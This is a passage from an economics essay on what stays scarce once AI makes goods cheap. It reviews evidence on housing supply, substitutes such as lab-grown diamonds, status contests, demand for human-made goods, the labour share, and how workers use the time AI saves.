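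But cities that once built freely now build more slowly. Glaeser and Gyourko calculate that the United States would have 15 million more homes if the housing stock had grown as fast between 2000 and 2020 as in the previous twenty years. In the Miami area, 44 per cent of new homes in the 1970s were built in attractive, low-density neighbourhoods, but by the 2010s only 12 per cent were. Glaeser and Gyourko think regulation is the most natural explanation, though they do not prove it, and they find little sign that neighbourhoods have run out of room.

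Louie, Mondragon and Wieland (2025), in *Supply Constraints Do Not Explain House Price and Quantity Growth*, challenge this view. If tight rules and difficult geography stop builders from responding to demand, rising incomes should push prices up more in cities with tight limits and add more homes in the others. Using four standard measures of these limits, they found neither pattern between 2000 and 2020. Cities where incomes grew equally fast had the same growth in prices and the same growth in the number of homes, whether their limits were tight or loose. They found the same result for the shift to working from home, which suddenly increased demand for housing.

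The economist Salim Furth objects that a city's total income depends on how easily it can add homes, because people cannot move in without them. Louie and colleagues reply in *Response to Furth (2025)* that this does not matter, because the way prices and quantities move together still shows how builders respond. They conclude that either cities respond more alike than economists thought or the usual measures of limits on building are poor. They do not claim that new homes have no effect on prices.

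Auckland, New Zealand, provides more direct evidence. In 2016 the city allowed denser building on about three-quarters of its residential land. *Can zoning reform increase housing construction?* (Greenaway-McGrevy, 2025) compares Auckland with a weighted mix of other places, chosen to show how it would have developed without the reform, and finds that permits for new homes per person roughly doubled within five years. Using the same method, *Can Zoning Reform Reduce Housing Costs?* (Greenaway-McGrevy and So, 2024) estimates that rents after six years would have been about 28 per cent higher without the reform.

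One city cannot settle the dispute about America, but Auckland shows that building restrictions can cause part of what looks like a natural shortage of land. That part need not get worse as people get richer. But flats overlooking a particular park would still be scarce, however many towers a city allowed.

### When a substitute ends a scarcity

High prices also encourage people to find substitutes. Trammell points out that economies have moved from animal power to coal, oil, gas and solar energy, and that farmers have learned to grow more food on less land. Knoll and colleagues found that the real price of farmland still more than doubled after 1900, but incomes rose several times over, so farmland became cheaper relative to incomes.

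Trammell's other example is Coca-Cola. Americans buy far more soft drinks than they did in 1940, and only one company can make the original Coke. Yet Coke's share of American spending on soft drinks fell from over 50 per cent to under 20, because high profits attracted hundreds of new drinks. If Coke's only rival had been one kind of lemonade, people would have had all the lemonade they wanted and paid ever more for Coke.

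A fixed stock of something can lose its rent even without a substitute, if each unit becomes more productive. Song simulates this for computer chips. If demand for computing is fixed and AI gets more out of every chip, the rent from chips falls from 64 to almost nothing. If chips instead put a hard limit on output and people still want more, the rent rises from 446 to 607.

A close substitute can lower the price of a status good, as it has with diamonds. *Diamonds may not be forever, at least in value terms* (Randall, 2026) reports that the average price of a one-carat natural diamond fell from $8,007 in September 2021 to about $3,898 five years later. Laboratories now make stones with the same chemistry for around $450, when a comparable natural one costs about $3,000. In 2025, 61 per cent of engagement rings sold had a laboratory-made centre stone. The price of laboratory stones has also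 fallen, by 96 per cent since 2020, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Lab-grown diamond prices plunge 96% as global production surges*.

Competition for status continued after the shortage ended. Prices for natural stones above two carats have started rising again, and auctioneers valued an eight-carat blue diamond at $2 million or more before a London auction in September 2026. Owners can also try to restore scarcity. The mining company De Beers's index of rough-diamond prices fell 16 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to IDEX's *Are Diamond Prices Really Rising?*, and the company is now closing one of its main mines for more than two years to limit supply. Laboratories have greatly benefited buyers who want a beautiful stone, but buyers who want one that few others can afford have had to look for something rarer.

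Location is harder to replace than a diamond because much of its value comes from the people and jobs nearby. Even so, fixed-supply goods are far from dominating the economy. Trammell's list includes natural beaches, historical objects and cleared flight paths for private jets, and he accepts that any of them could in principle come to account for most spending. Mining, the largest example he quantifies, makes up 1.2 per cent of the American economy. The same arguments apply to human labour, which is also in limited supply.

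### Goods that people buy to beat their rivals

A contest good is one whose usefulness depends on outspending rivals, so people can keep spending more on it even though machines can make any amount of it. Trammell's examples include lawyers, advertising, hacking and defences against it, beauty products and weapons.

Suppose two firms compete for a contract worth $1 million, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of their total advertising. Each will spend $250,000, because at that point another dollar of advertising raises its chance of winning by one in a million, which is worth a dollar. If AI cuts the price of advertising to a tenth, each firm buys ten times as much, still spends $250,000 and still has an even chance. If the whole economy grows tenfold and the contract becomes worth $10 million, each firm spends $2.5 million, so spending on the contest remains the same share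 of the economy.

Trammell regards this as the natural middle case. It holds when a good's value to a buyer depends on the buyer's share of the total, so that doubling everyone's use of the good halves the value of one more unit. If the value falls faster, spending on the good shrinks relative to the economy. In a lawsuit, for example, both sides' lawyers may eventually find every useful document and argument, so the judge decides on the merits. Cheaper legal work would then save both sides money, because they would have no use for more of it.

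Spending grows as a share of the economy if the value of one more unit falls more slowly than the total rises. This can happen when heavy spending on both sides removes luck, so that whoever spends slightly more almost always wins. Trammell gives war as an example. In the contract example, suppose that a firm that advertises twice as much as its rival is four times as likely to win, instead of twice. Each firm then spends $500,000, and their combined spending equals the full value of the contract.

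Contest spending uses up work, energy and machines, whereas rent for land passes from one person to another. If two competing firms both halved their advertising, each would have the same chance of winning as before and would save money, but neither will do so alone. Some of this spending has other uses, since advertising can tell people about a product they want and a better defence against hackers protects customers as well as the firm.

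AI could ease some contests and intensify others. It might help courts decide cases on their merits sooner, which would reduce spending on lawyers, but automated advertising might make small differences in budget more decisive. No study has measured which effect is larger, so the argument that contests will use up the gains from AI rests on examples rather than estimates.

Very rich people may also compete for status by investing. Trammell notes that some already accept lower returns to own sports teams, newspapers or famous hotels, and he thinks Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos founded their rocket companies partly for status. Money invested in rockets does not bid up the price of a beach. But people who compete by building up assets keep more of their wealth than those who compete by spending it, so he expects them to own a growing share of all wealth.

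## Whether demand for human-made goods would keep people at work

Human time is also limited. If machines could make everything else, people who wanted to stand out might pay for other people's work, which would preserve jobs. They would be buying human-made goods, meaning goods and services that people value partly because a person provides them, even if a machine could too. Live concerts and hand-sewn suits are examples.

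### A machine that makes everything

*A world without work?* (2025), an article in *Economics and Philosophy*, makes this argument with a thought experiment in which someone invents a machine that produces all goods and most services at no cost. At first only some people have one. Whatever it makes becomes cheap, and anything that still takes human labour becomes expensive by comparison. Once everyone has one, the price of whatever it makes falls to zero.

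Under AI abundance, a pair of designer trainers that costs €870 today would impress nobody, because anyone could have the same pair for free. But each person would still have only 24 hours in a day. The article therefore predicts that people who want status will look for goods that take other people's time to make. Paid work and money would survive. Since workers would already get ordinary goods free, they would in effect exchange their own time for other people's.

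Machines already sew shirts more cheaply than any tailor, and handmade shirts have become a luxury. One British shirtmaker offers to embroider initials on factory-made shirts, which makes them look handmade.

The article accepts that the argument fails if the machine can also copy people. A more practical difficulty is that other things besides human time would still be scarce. Nobody can make another original Van Gogh, the article's own example of a status good, or another plot on a particular beach. People could compete over these without hiring anyone, or compete at climbing or chess without buying much. The thought experiment shows that paid work could survive complete abundance, but not how much would survive.

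### What people buy as they get richer

In *What will be scarce?* (2026), the economist Alex Imas tries to show that demand for human-made goods would be large. His first example is Starbucks, which spent years automating its cafés and running them with fewer staff, then decided this was a mistake and is now hiring more baristas for each café. Coffee is easy to make by machine, so Imas concludes that customers were paying for something besides the coffee, though some may just have disliked waiting.

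Imas bases his main argument on the long decline in farm jobs. As food became cheaper, people ate more but spent a smaller share of their income on it, and workers moved to factories and then to services. He cites Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2021), who estimate that rising incomes explain over 75 per cent of such shifts between sectors and changes in relative prices only about a quarter. If AI makes people richer, he expects their spending to shift again, this time towards human-made goods.

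Joachim Hubmer finds that richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on things that take a lot of labour to produce. In 2022 the top fifth of American households by income spent 4.3 times as much overall as the bottom fifth, and the gap was much wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

These figures show what people spend money on, but not why. A family may hire a maths tutor because it wants a person, or because it wants maths taught well and no machine can do that yet. Only the first reason would keep the tutor employed once a machine taught equally well. Most services had no mechanical substitute while spending on them grew, so that growth is weak evidence that people prefer human work.

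### Paying more when others cannot have it

Imas's evidence about tastes comes from experiments. In *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, Imas and Madarász (2023) tested whether people want something more when others want it but cannot have it.

In the first experiment, 118 people in groups of four, six or eight could spend up to $15 on a T-shirt designed for the laboratory. They each wrote down the most they would pay. The experimenter then drew a price at random, and everyone who had offered more than that bought a shirt at the drawn price. Bidders who offered less than the shirt was worth to them could not lower the price, but could miss a purchase they would have wanted to make. In some sessions, the experimenter first rolled a die to bar one to three people from buying. The median offer was $5 in those sessions and $2.50 in the others, and the average offer was nearly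 50 per cent higher in the sessions where people were barred.

In an online study, 100 people made offers for a print of a painting, knowing that in one scenario a computer would bar 40 of them at random. The median offer rose from $4 to $6 in that scenario. Imas writes that exclusion "roughly doubled" what people would pay, but this fits only the median.

Another experiment helps explain the effect. Imas and Madarász told some online participants that the other people in their group wanted the print at least as much as they did. These participants offered $3.67 on average when one other person might be barred from buying, and 68 cents more when three might be. Participants who knew the others wanted the print less did not raise their offers. A general liking for rare things would have raised offers in both groups. In the first group, only about half offered more when more people might be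 barred, and a fifth offered less.

None of these experiments involved a choice between human and machine work, and a factory can limit the supply of T-shirts as easily as a tailor can. Imas links them to human labour through a 2026 study with Graelin Mandel, in which people bid for art prints after reading how much AI had been involved. Bidders valued human-made art 44 per cent more when the print was the only copy rather than one of many, but valued AI-generated art only 21 per cent more.

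Suppose a human print and an AI print would each sell for $100 as one of many copies. If each were the only copy, the human print would sell for $144 and the AI print for $121, so the AI print would gain nearly half as much from being unique. In practice the AI print would probably start below $100. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (McGurk and Khachaturov, 2026) reports that, in the same study, even slight AI involvement sharply reduced what people would pay.

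People also prefer human writing, at least when they know who wrote it. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* reports that over 27,000 participants rated poems and stories lower when told that a computer had written them. Readers don't have to spend money to give a low rating, however, and some buyers pay a great deal for machine art. A portrait of Alan Turing by a robot called Ai-Da sold for $1.08 million in November 2024, according to Columbia Business School. Machine-made work can evidently be a status good too, at least while it is unusual.

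The experiments support a modest premium for human work in art. They provide little evidence about nursing or teaching. A higher price for a print also does not by itself give the artist more hours of work.

### How workers could end up with nearly all income

Even a weak taste for human-made goods could have a large effect on the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital and land. Standard models of full automation predict that this share would fall towards zero. Trammell's Forethought essay gives an example in which it rises towards 100 per cent instead. A person's satisfaction is

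10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods she has and L the quantity of human-made goods. Machine-made goods can give her up to 10 units of satisfaction and human-made goods at most 1, so she could live very well without the human-made ones.

An extra machine-made good is worth 10 × e^(−K) to her, and an extra human-made good is worth e^(−L). Prices settle in proportion to these values, because otherwise people would buy less of one and more of the other. If human-made goods take only labour to produce and machine-made goods take none, then

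labour share = L × e^(−L) / (L × e^(−L) + 10 × K × e^(−K))

The table applies this formula with one unit of human-made goods per person. That quantity cannot grow much because the number of workers per person cannot grow much either.

| Machine-made goods per person (K) | Machine-made goods that one human-made good would buy | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.74 | 20% |
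| 5 | 5.5 | 52% |
| 10 | 810 | 99% |

When K doubles from 5 to 10, the value of one more machine-made good falls to less than a hundredth of what it was. People have twice as many of these goods but spend far less on them in total, and they spend the difference on human-made goods. In the last row, human-made goods take almost all spending but provide only about 6 per cent of people's satisfaction. Song's model of land works the same way when people tire quickly of automated goods, with landowners in place of workers.

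Labour could receive a large share of income without many people having jobs, since a few famous entertainers could earn most of that share. Workers' total pay could also rise while their share fell. If the economy grew 100-fold and the labour share fell from 60 per cent to 3 per cent, workers as a group would earn five times as much as before. Trammell thinks wages could rise, because people would keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage over them, but he does not rule out wages falling to zero.

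### Why Trammell still expects the share to fall

Trammell doubts that the satisfaction from machine-made goods would stay limited to 10. He imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 reasoning that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and then spend nearly everything on songs. A thousand years later, almost no spending goes to singers. He thinks this is mostly because people invented goods such as cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace.

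His formula can include invention if machine-made goods contribute N × (1 − e^(−K/N)), where N is the most satisfaction they can give. Inventing new kinds of goods raises N. Suppose N and K both start at 10, which makes the labour share 9 per cent, and K then grows to 100.

| Limit on satisfaction from machine-made goods (N) after K grows tenfold | Labour share |
|---|---|
| 10 (nothing new) | 99% |
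| 20 | 35% |
| 50 | 3% |
| 100 | 1% |

In this example, the labour share falls if new goods more than roughly triple the limit while output grows tenfold. Nobody can observe N directly, so the best evidence is how the labour share has changed in the past.

Hubmer's *The Race Between Preferences and Technology* (2023) studied that history for the United States, using a model with 362 kinds of goods. He found two trends that should have helped workers. Capital goods, such as machinery, became cheaper relative to consumer goods, and people bought more labour-intensive things as they grew richer. The labour share fell anyway because new technology made capital more useful, which outweighed both trends. Trammell thinks new kinds of goods caused much of this, although Hubmer does not present his results that way. AI could strengthen the effect by helping to invent new uses for machines.

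Limited time is another reason for doubt. A concert takes an evening that the listener could have spent on something else. In another of Trammell's formulas, a person divides her time between human-made goods and machine-made ones, and her satisfaction is

(1 − L) × N × (1 − e^(−K)) + L

Here L is the share of her time that she gives to human-made goods, and N measures the quality of machine-made goods. An hour with human-made goods is always worth 1, and an hour with machine-made goods is worth about N if K is large. She then spends all her time on human-made goods if N is 0.8, but if N is 1.2 she spends none on them, even if they are free. Trammell compares the second case to riders who prefer driverless taxis and would not take a taxi with a driver at any price.

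The formula is too extreme, because people get bored. Someone who slightly preferred machine-made films would probably still go to the theatre now and then. But the same problem arises whenever a human-made good uses up something people cannot easily get more of. A meal cooked by a person takes up appetite, for instance, and handmade furniture takes up space.

Competition for status might not help workers either. The rich could spend their money on land or contest goods instead of human service, or compete over who owns the most, which requires no workers once machines can build machines. Trammell points out that two people racing to build up capital could in principle push the labour share towards zero alone, because their holdings would keep growing relative to everything else.

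### Where Imas and Trammell disagree

Imas accepts that labour's share of income may fall and that land, energy and computing power may absorb much of the gain from AI. But he claims that spending and jobs will move towards human-made goods, which will remain a substantial part of the economy. He also thinks that demand for these goods would help prevent a collapse in consumer spending.

He thinks Trammell is asking what happens in the very long run, while his own question is where people will work once AI makes ordinary goods cheap. He adds that craft workers lost their jobs to factories when most households could afford only the cheapest shirt or chair. Richer households might go back to buying handmade ones, as billionaires already do.

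Trammell replied in a comment on the essay that rich people have spent more than poor people on human performers since the Dark Ages, yet we still spend almost nothing on them now that we are hundreds of times richer. What today's billionaires buy is therefore a poor guide to what ordinary people will buy when they are equally rich. Someone in medieval England with 40 times the average income could have spent much of it on human service. Nobody could have predicted from that how an American spends $40,000 a year in 2026, because most of what the American buys did not exist then.

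This is a strong objection to predicting the future from what rich people buy today. It also applies to Imas's claim that human-made goods will remain a substantial part of the economy, because their share will depend on what else people can buy. But performers are a small part of the workforce Imas describes. Wages in the arts, entertainment and recreation are less than 0.6 per cent of American output, while he counts nearly 50 million Americans working in fields such as education, care and hospitality.

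Nobody knows how many of those 50 million have jobs because customers want a person, and how many because no machine can yet do the work. The historical record can't show this, because patients have never been able to choose between a nurse and an equally capable robot. Trammell grants that people may never prefer any machine to the footballer Lionel Messi or the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. He expects human-made goods to slow the fall in the labour share without reversing it. His argument about new goods seems more likely to be right about the long run, but human service could still employ many people for decades.

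### Work that exists because of rivalry

In such a period, competition for status would create jobs and give people a reason to take them. In the thought experiment with the free machine, nobody needs a wage to live on, but people still work to earn the money to hire one another.

Suppose a thousand people with equal hourly pay each want ten hours a week of personal services, such as lessons and massages, and would not give up more free time for the services alone. They have to provide those 10,000 hours themselves, so they work ten hours each on average. If they all try to outdo one another by buying twenty hours, they have to work twenty hours each on average. They get more services, but they lose an average of ten hours of free time each without gaining rank.

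Competition over land mostly moves money between people, but when people compete by hiring others, each extra hour of service takes up an hour of someone else's time.

Some demand for human-made goods has nothing to do with status. A dying patient may want a person at her bedside, and she loses nothing if every other patient has one too. But she can use only so many hours of company. Imas stresses status because people who compare themselves with others are hard to satisfy, so their spending can keep growing as they get richer. If he is right, this growing demand would dependably provide jobs, but also leave people with less leisure.

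People might still work much less than they do now. *A world without work?* suggests that free goods would act like a generous basic income, so workers could turn down jobs they disliked and employers would have to offer something worth having. Those who cared little about status could choose not to work at all.

### Who would serve and who would be served

This freedom depends on everyone having a machine. If a few people owned the machines and charged for what the machines made, everyone else would need wages to buy food, and many would become butlers and footmen, as Meade feared. They would work because they were poor, while their employers competed to have the largest staff.

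It would be hard to employ everyone in providing human-made goods and services. Suppose 1 per cent of people own the machines and the other 99 per cent live by serving them for 40 hours a week. Each owner would receive 3,960 hours of service a week, enough to have about 24 people working for her at all times. If workers spent half their wages on one another's services, each owner would need to employ about 50 people instead of 99. Human work has more customers when income is shared more widely.

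Under Trammell's first formula, if there are five machine-made goods for every human-made one, a person with an average income spends about half of it on human-made goods. A very rich person spends about five-sixths, and someone with less than 38 per cent of the average income buys none. The formula therefore suggests that in an economy with a few rich people and many poor ones, many people would offer their services but few could pay for them.

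McGurk and Khachaturov expect such a divide. They think the buyers would mainly be people who gain from owning AI and the machines it runs on, and institutions that need a person to answer for decisions. They concede that this market might pay well but give few people a living. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet systematically shown that people want human-made goods more when the price goes up, as would be the case for some status goods.

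The number of jobs also depends on which services people want. One singer can perform for 50,000 people at once, but giving each of them an hour of private tutoring would take 50,000 hours of work. If the money went to stars, human-made goods could take a large share of spending but employ very few people. Care and teaching would employ many more, but the workers might not be the ones who gain. McGurk and Khachaturov point out that women, migrants and people with low incomes do much of today's care work.

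An agency or online platform that controls access to customers could keep most of what those customers pay for a human carer. It could gain further power by certifying that a person did the work, which will matter more as machines get better at imitating people. McGurk and Khachaturov therefore want workers to be able to take proof of their work from one platform to another. Otherwise, a carer who left would have to rebuild her reputation from nothing, and the platform would have little reason to pay her more.

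## What workers do with the time AI saves

Many people already use AI to finish tasks sooner, so researchers can begin to study what happens to the time saved. A worker who finishes her reports an hour early could go home, take longer breaks or start on something else, or her employer could give her more reports to write.

Most workers have saved only a little time with AI so far. In the euro area, the median worker who used AI in 2026 reported saving three hours a week, according to a European Central Bank survey in 11 countries (Cyprus Mail, *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study*, 2026). In the United States, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues surveyed 20,275 workers for *AI and Time at Work* (2026) and found that a third used AI regularly and saved at least an hour a week. The 9 per cent who said they saved eight hours or more accounted for over half of all the time saved.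 The survey didn't use a random sample, so these shares are approximate. The share of employed Americans who used generative AI for work in a given week rose from 28.2 per cent in late 2024 to 39.2 per cent in mid-2026, according to the FRED Blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

Saving time doesn't necessarily mean working less. In the American survey behind FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026), people estimate how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without AI. Someone who answers "three" may still have worked her usual 40. Using AI also takes time. Workers in a survey reported by the Miami Herald's *AI is cutting hours of office work* said they saved about 11 hours a week but spent more than six checking the AI's output, fixing its mistakes and trying again. If their estimates left this out, they gained less than five hours.

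### Working hours in Denmark and the United States

Denmark has the best records for checking whether AI changes working hours. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official monthly records of pay and hours. The workers came from 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, including software development, teaching and office work. The study compared chatbot users with similar non-users in the same occupation, before and after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

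Two years later, using chatbots had not measurably changed hours or earnings, and the estimates rule out an average effect of more than 2 per cent. Even people who said they saved over an hour a day had no measurable gain in earnings.

In the 2025 version of the study, users reported saving an average of 2.8 per cent of their working hours, or about an hour a week, according to Tech.co's *Study: AI is Creating More Tasks for Workers*. If they had all cut their paid hours by this much, the official records would probably have shown it. Instead, 85 per cent of users said they spent the saved time on other tasks, about 30 per cent spent more time on the task that AI had speeded up, and fewer than 10 per cent took more breaks or leisure (users could give more than one answer).

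The Danish workers' pay had not risen, so this result does not show that the income effect has disappeared. Under Boppart and Krusell's rule, with ν at 0.22, even a 3 per cent raise would shorten a 37-hour week by only about a quarter of an hour, too little for the study to detect.

American time diaries suggest that AI makes people work longer. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) ranked occupations by how much generative AI could help with their tasks, then compared American Time Use Survey diaries from 2022 and 2023. After ChatGPT's release, people in occupations three-quarters of the way up the ranking gained 3.75 hours of work a week and lost 3.85 hours of leisure, relative to people in occupations a quarter of the way up.

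They also studied the whole period from 2004 to 2023, measuring how closely each occupation's tasks matched the most heavily cited AI patents. The same step up the ranking was associated with 2.25 more hours of work a week, or about 1.15 more when they compared each occupation only with itself over time. People cut back on socialising, relaxing and travel rather than screen time.

The figure for 2023 seems too large for ChatGPT to explain by itself. Jiang and colleagues measured whether AI could help with a job, not whether workers used it. Even if the share of workers using ChatGPT in 2023 was 30 percentage points higher in the more exposed occupations than in the less exposed ones, which is a generous assumption given how few Americans used it for work even a year later, each user would have had to work 12.5 more hours a week to account for the figure if only users' hours changed. Employers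 may also have expected more of everyone else, but only 4 per cent of Danish workers who didn't use chatbots said that chatbots had given them new work.

Changes in remote work after the pandemic might explain part of the increase, because people in jobs highly exposed to AI can often work from home. The estimate of 1.15 hours is more believable, but it mostly reflects older kinds of AI.

### How saved time turns into more work

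An employer can ask workers to use the time AI saves to produce more. In June 2025, the technology chief of a software company told its engineers to double their output within a year, measured by the number of code changes each made. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there until April 2026, when the company roughly reached the target. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the increase, so most of it came from more changes per day, although the days themselves may have become longer.

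Higher expectations are common elsewhere too. Where almost everyone uses AI, 66 per cent of the American workers surveyed by Lazer and colleagues said their employer expected more of them than before, compared with 25 per cent where only a few people use it. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey in several countries, found that about 30 per cent of government workers who used AI said it had raised what was expected of them. The share was 46 per cent in an American poll of people with computer-based jobs, reported in EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* (2026). Hubstaff, which sells time-tracking software, commissioned the poll.

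Workers may also take on more work without being told to. For *AI Doesn't Reduce Work*, Ranganathan and Ye (2026) studied an American technology company with about 200 employees from April to December 2025. They observed staff at the office two days a week and interviewed about forty people (Isarta, *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*). The company offered everyone an AI subscription but did not require anyone to use it (ITPro). Counts, writing for the University of California, reports that employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day, often unasked. Some wrote code while AI wrote another version, or revived old projects because AI could work on them in the background. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recognises this from his own work and finds it exhausting.

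The study shows in detail how AI can make work more intense, with people doing more in each hour. But it covered one company and had no comparison group without AI, so it can't show how much longer people worked because of AI.

AI also creates new tasks. In Danish workplaces that did not promote chatbots, 8 per cent of users had taken on new tasks because of them, and 5 per cent were doing more of the same tasks. Some of the new work falls on people who don't use AI. About 10 per cent of teachers who had never used a chatbot reported extra work, mostly from monitoring and responding to their students' use of AI.

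Pay tied to output gives people another reason to keep working. Suppose a freelance writer earns $100 an article and spends five hours on each, which is $20 an hour. If AI halves the time, she earns $40 an hour and could work more or less. If rivals with the same tools then push the price down to $50, she is back to $20 an hour. To earn what she did before, she has to work just as long and write twice as many articles, and her customers receive the whole gain.

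AI can also help employers see how hard people work and reward them for it. Jiang and colleagues found that after many Americans began working from home in 2020, hours in jobs people could do remotely rose more where employers could use AI to direct and evaluate staff.

### How saved time turns into slack

Workers can also keep the time for themselves. Suh and Oh surveyed 5,512 South Korean workers in mid-2025 for *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026). They asked how many hours people actually worked, separately from how long they were at the workplace, and how AI had changed the time each task took. People who had used AI in the previous week saved an average of 3.8 per cent of their working time, though about half saved almost nothing. Those who saved more time did not increase their output more; the correlation between the two was 0.008, where 0 means no link and 1 means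 a perfect match.

Suh and Oh conclude that workers mainly took the gain as leisure on the job, but their own figures suggest that leisure explains less of the saving than they say. AI users spent 1.3 percentage points more of their time at work on breaks and other leisure. In a 40-hour week with 36 hours of actual work, that is about half an hour, while a saving of 3.8 per cent is about 80 minutes. The rest may have gone into shorter days, or workers may have misjudged how much time they saved.

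The Korean result still looks very different from the Danish one, perhaps partly because Humlum and Vestergaard asked people directly what they did with the saved time, and few people like to admit to taking breaks. Workers also have a reason not to tell their managers that they finish early, since the managers may give them more to do. Where an employer expects a fixed amount of work, they can take longer breaks without anyone noticing a change in output. Suh and Oh found that people who saved more time reported a greater rise in job satisfaction, even after allowing for changes in output.

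Going home early is harder for many employees. Someone paid by the hour loses money if she leaves early, so she may prefer to work more slowly. A self-employed translator paid a fixed fee can stop when the job is done, but she has the same reason as the freelance writer to take on another. Managers may have more freedom than their staff. Bosses tend to say that AI has shortened their working day, but most ordinary workers disagree (Cawley, 2026, *Bosses say using AI has shrunk their working day*).

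Evidence from workplace software is mixed. ActivTrak's *AI Is Accelerating Work, Not Replacing It* (2026) draws on 443 million hours of activity by 163,638 employees and finds that the average workday became 2 per cent shorter, or about ten minutes in an eight-hour day. ActivTrak also found that productive hours on Saturdays rose by 46 per cent, but that the share of employees with healthy work patterns rose from 66 to 75 per cent. Fortune (2026) reports from these data that AI saved users no time in any kind of activity, and that the average stretch of uninterrupted work became 9 per cent shorter. *Employees Who Use AI End Up Working Vastly More Time Per Day* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that heavy AI users spend up to 90 minutes a day more at work. But people with too much to do have the most reason to use AI, so long hours may lead to heavy use rather than the other way round.

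### Competing with colleagues or working for profit

People can work longer or harder for reasons other than competing for position. A software company that doubles its targets because it can sell more software is pursuing profit, and its customers get something for the extra work. By contrast, suppose two analysts are competing for the same promotion, and each writes ten reports in a 40-hour week. AI halves the time a report takes, so both could write ten in 20 hours and have the same chance as before. But if one writes twelve, the other has to write twelve as well, and they may end up writing twenty each in 40 hours. Their employer gets twice as many reports, but neither analyst is any closer to the promotion.

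An analyst might work extra hours because her employer has set a higher target for everyone, or only to keep up with a colleague. We could tell which by asking whether she would still work those hours if her colleague cut back. She would do so only if she had the higher target to meet.

Competition between firms can have the same effect on hours even if no one cares about status. If two translation agencies both use AI, each has to cut its prices or lose customers to the other. Their translators may have to produce more for the same pay, but customers get cheaper translations. The extra work cancels out only when the firms produce contest goods, such as advertising aimed at each other's customers.

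Jiang and colleagues found that hours rose more where workers had few employers to choose from and where firms faced strong competition for customers. They think these workers received little of the gain from AI, so they had no extra income that would lead them to want more free time. This explanation involves profit and bargaining power and doesn't require competition for status.

The other evidence fits several motives. In workplaces where almost everyone uses AI, employers may expect more because they have seen what it can do, or because the most ambitious employees have set a faster pace. The staff whom Ranganathan and Ye observed may have taken on extra work out of ambition, fear or enthusiasm. In *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation*, Gans models workers who give unpaid time to tasks they enjoy, so two jobs with the same paid hours can involve different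 amounts of work. Long hours at AI companies would be just as hard to interpret, since staff might be working for valuable shares, out of interest in the work or to beat a rival to the next model.

None of these studies measured how much people cared about their rank. An employer could test whether this concern affects working hours by telling a random half of its staff how much their colleagues produce with AI, while leaving everyone's targets and pay unchanged. If the informed half then worked longer than the rest, comparison with colleagues would be the likely reason.

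### Time saved at home

People also use AI for personal tasks, such as looking for a job, studying or comparing products, where no employer can claim the time saved. In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) used browsing records from home computers to study what American households did online between 2021 and 2024. Households that started using ChatGPT spent much more time on leisure websites and about the same time as before on productive ones.

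Families who take up ChatGPT may differ from others in many ways. Someone who has just lost her job, for example, might both start using it and spend more time online. Blank and colleagues therefore measured how much of their online time 42,886 households spent on websites that a chatbot could partly replace in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A household one standard deviation higher on this measure was about 2.5 percentage points more likely to use ChatGPT by the end of 2024, and its leisure browsing grew by about 4 per cent more.

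If ChatGPT caused all of that extra growth, leisure browsing would have risen to about 4.5 times its previous level in the small share of additional households that adopted ChatGPT. This estimate divides the effect on leisure by the effect on adoption, and is fragile because the effect on adoption is so small. If one percentage point of the 4 per cent had some other cause, the estimate would fall to about three times.

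Blank and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT roughly doubled the efficiency of productive tasks online and so freed time for leisure. But productive browsing didn't fall, as it should have if people had moved time from productive websites to leisure ones. By the same method, total browsing on home computers more than tripled, so most of the extra leisure browsing must have replaced something else, such as television, phone use, sleep or work. People may have got more done in the same productive time, which would be a gain but would not explain where the extra leisure came from.

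This may also explain why the result is consistent with Jiang and colleagues' finding that leisure fell. People could spend more time on gaming websites while having less free time overall. Most housework and care does not happen on a computer, so a chatbot that shortens a search for insurance does not shorten the cooking or washing.

### From assistants to AI that replaces whole jobs

All this evidence is about AI that helps people do their jobs. The American diaries end in 2023 and the Danish records in 2024, well before AI could do a week's work by itself.

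Small savings also have different effects from large ones. Suppose ten people each work 40 hours a week. If AI saves each of them one hour, the total is ten hours, a quarter of one job, which they can easily fill with other tasks and longer breaks. If it saves each of them 20 hours, the total equals five full-time jobs. The employer could then keep five people, keep all ten on 20 hours each, or keep all ten full-time and try to sell twice as much. We can learn little about which an employer would choose from how people use one spare hour. By the end of 2024, Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots had not measurably changed how many people they employed, so few employers there seem to have faced this choice yet.

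AI can lengthen a worker's day just before it makes her unnecessary. As long as a job needs a person for one step, faster machines make her time at that step more valuable. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, AI wrote so much code that each reviewer had to check about twice as many changes. Within months of the new target, however, automated tools were reviewing more changes than people were, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. If a machine could check code equally well, the company would have no reason to pay a reviewer for an extra hour. We therefore can't assume that people will work longer as AI improves just because AI assistants have made some of them busier.

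The evidence on pay is more useful for a forecast. Danish workers who said that AI saved them over an hour a day had received no measurable raise after two years, even in occupations where employers can easily adjust individual pay. Employers who don't share the gain with workers they still need have even less reason to share it with those they replace. The South Korean workers still had jobs, so they could take some of the time AI saved as longer breaks. Someone whose whole job goes to a machine needs another source of income to enjoy her free time.

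## Free time when income no longer comes from wages

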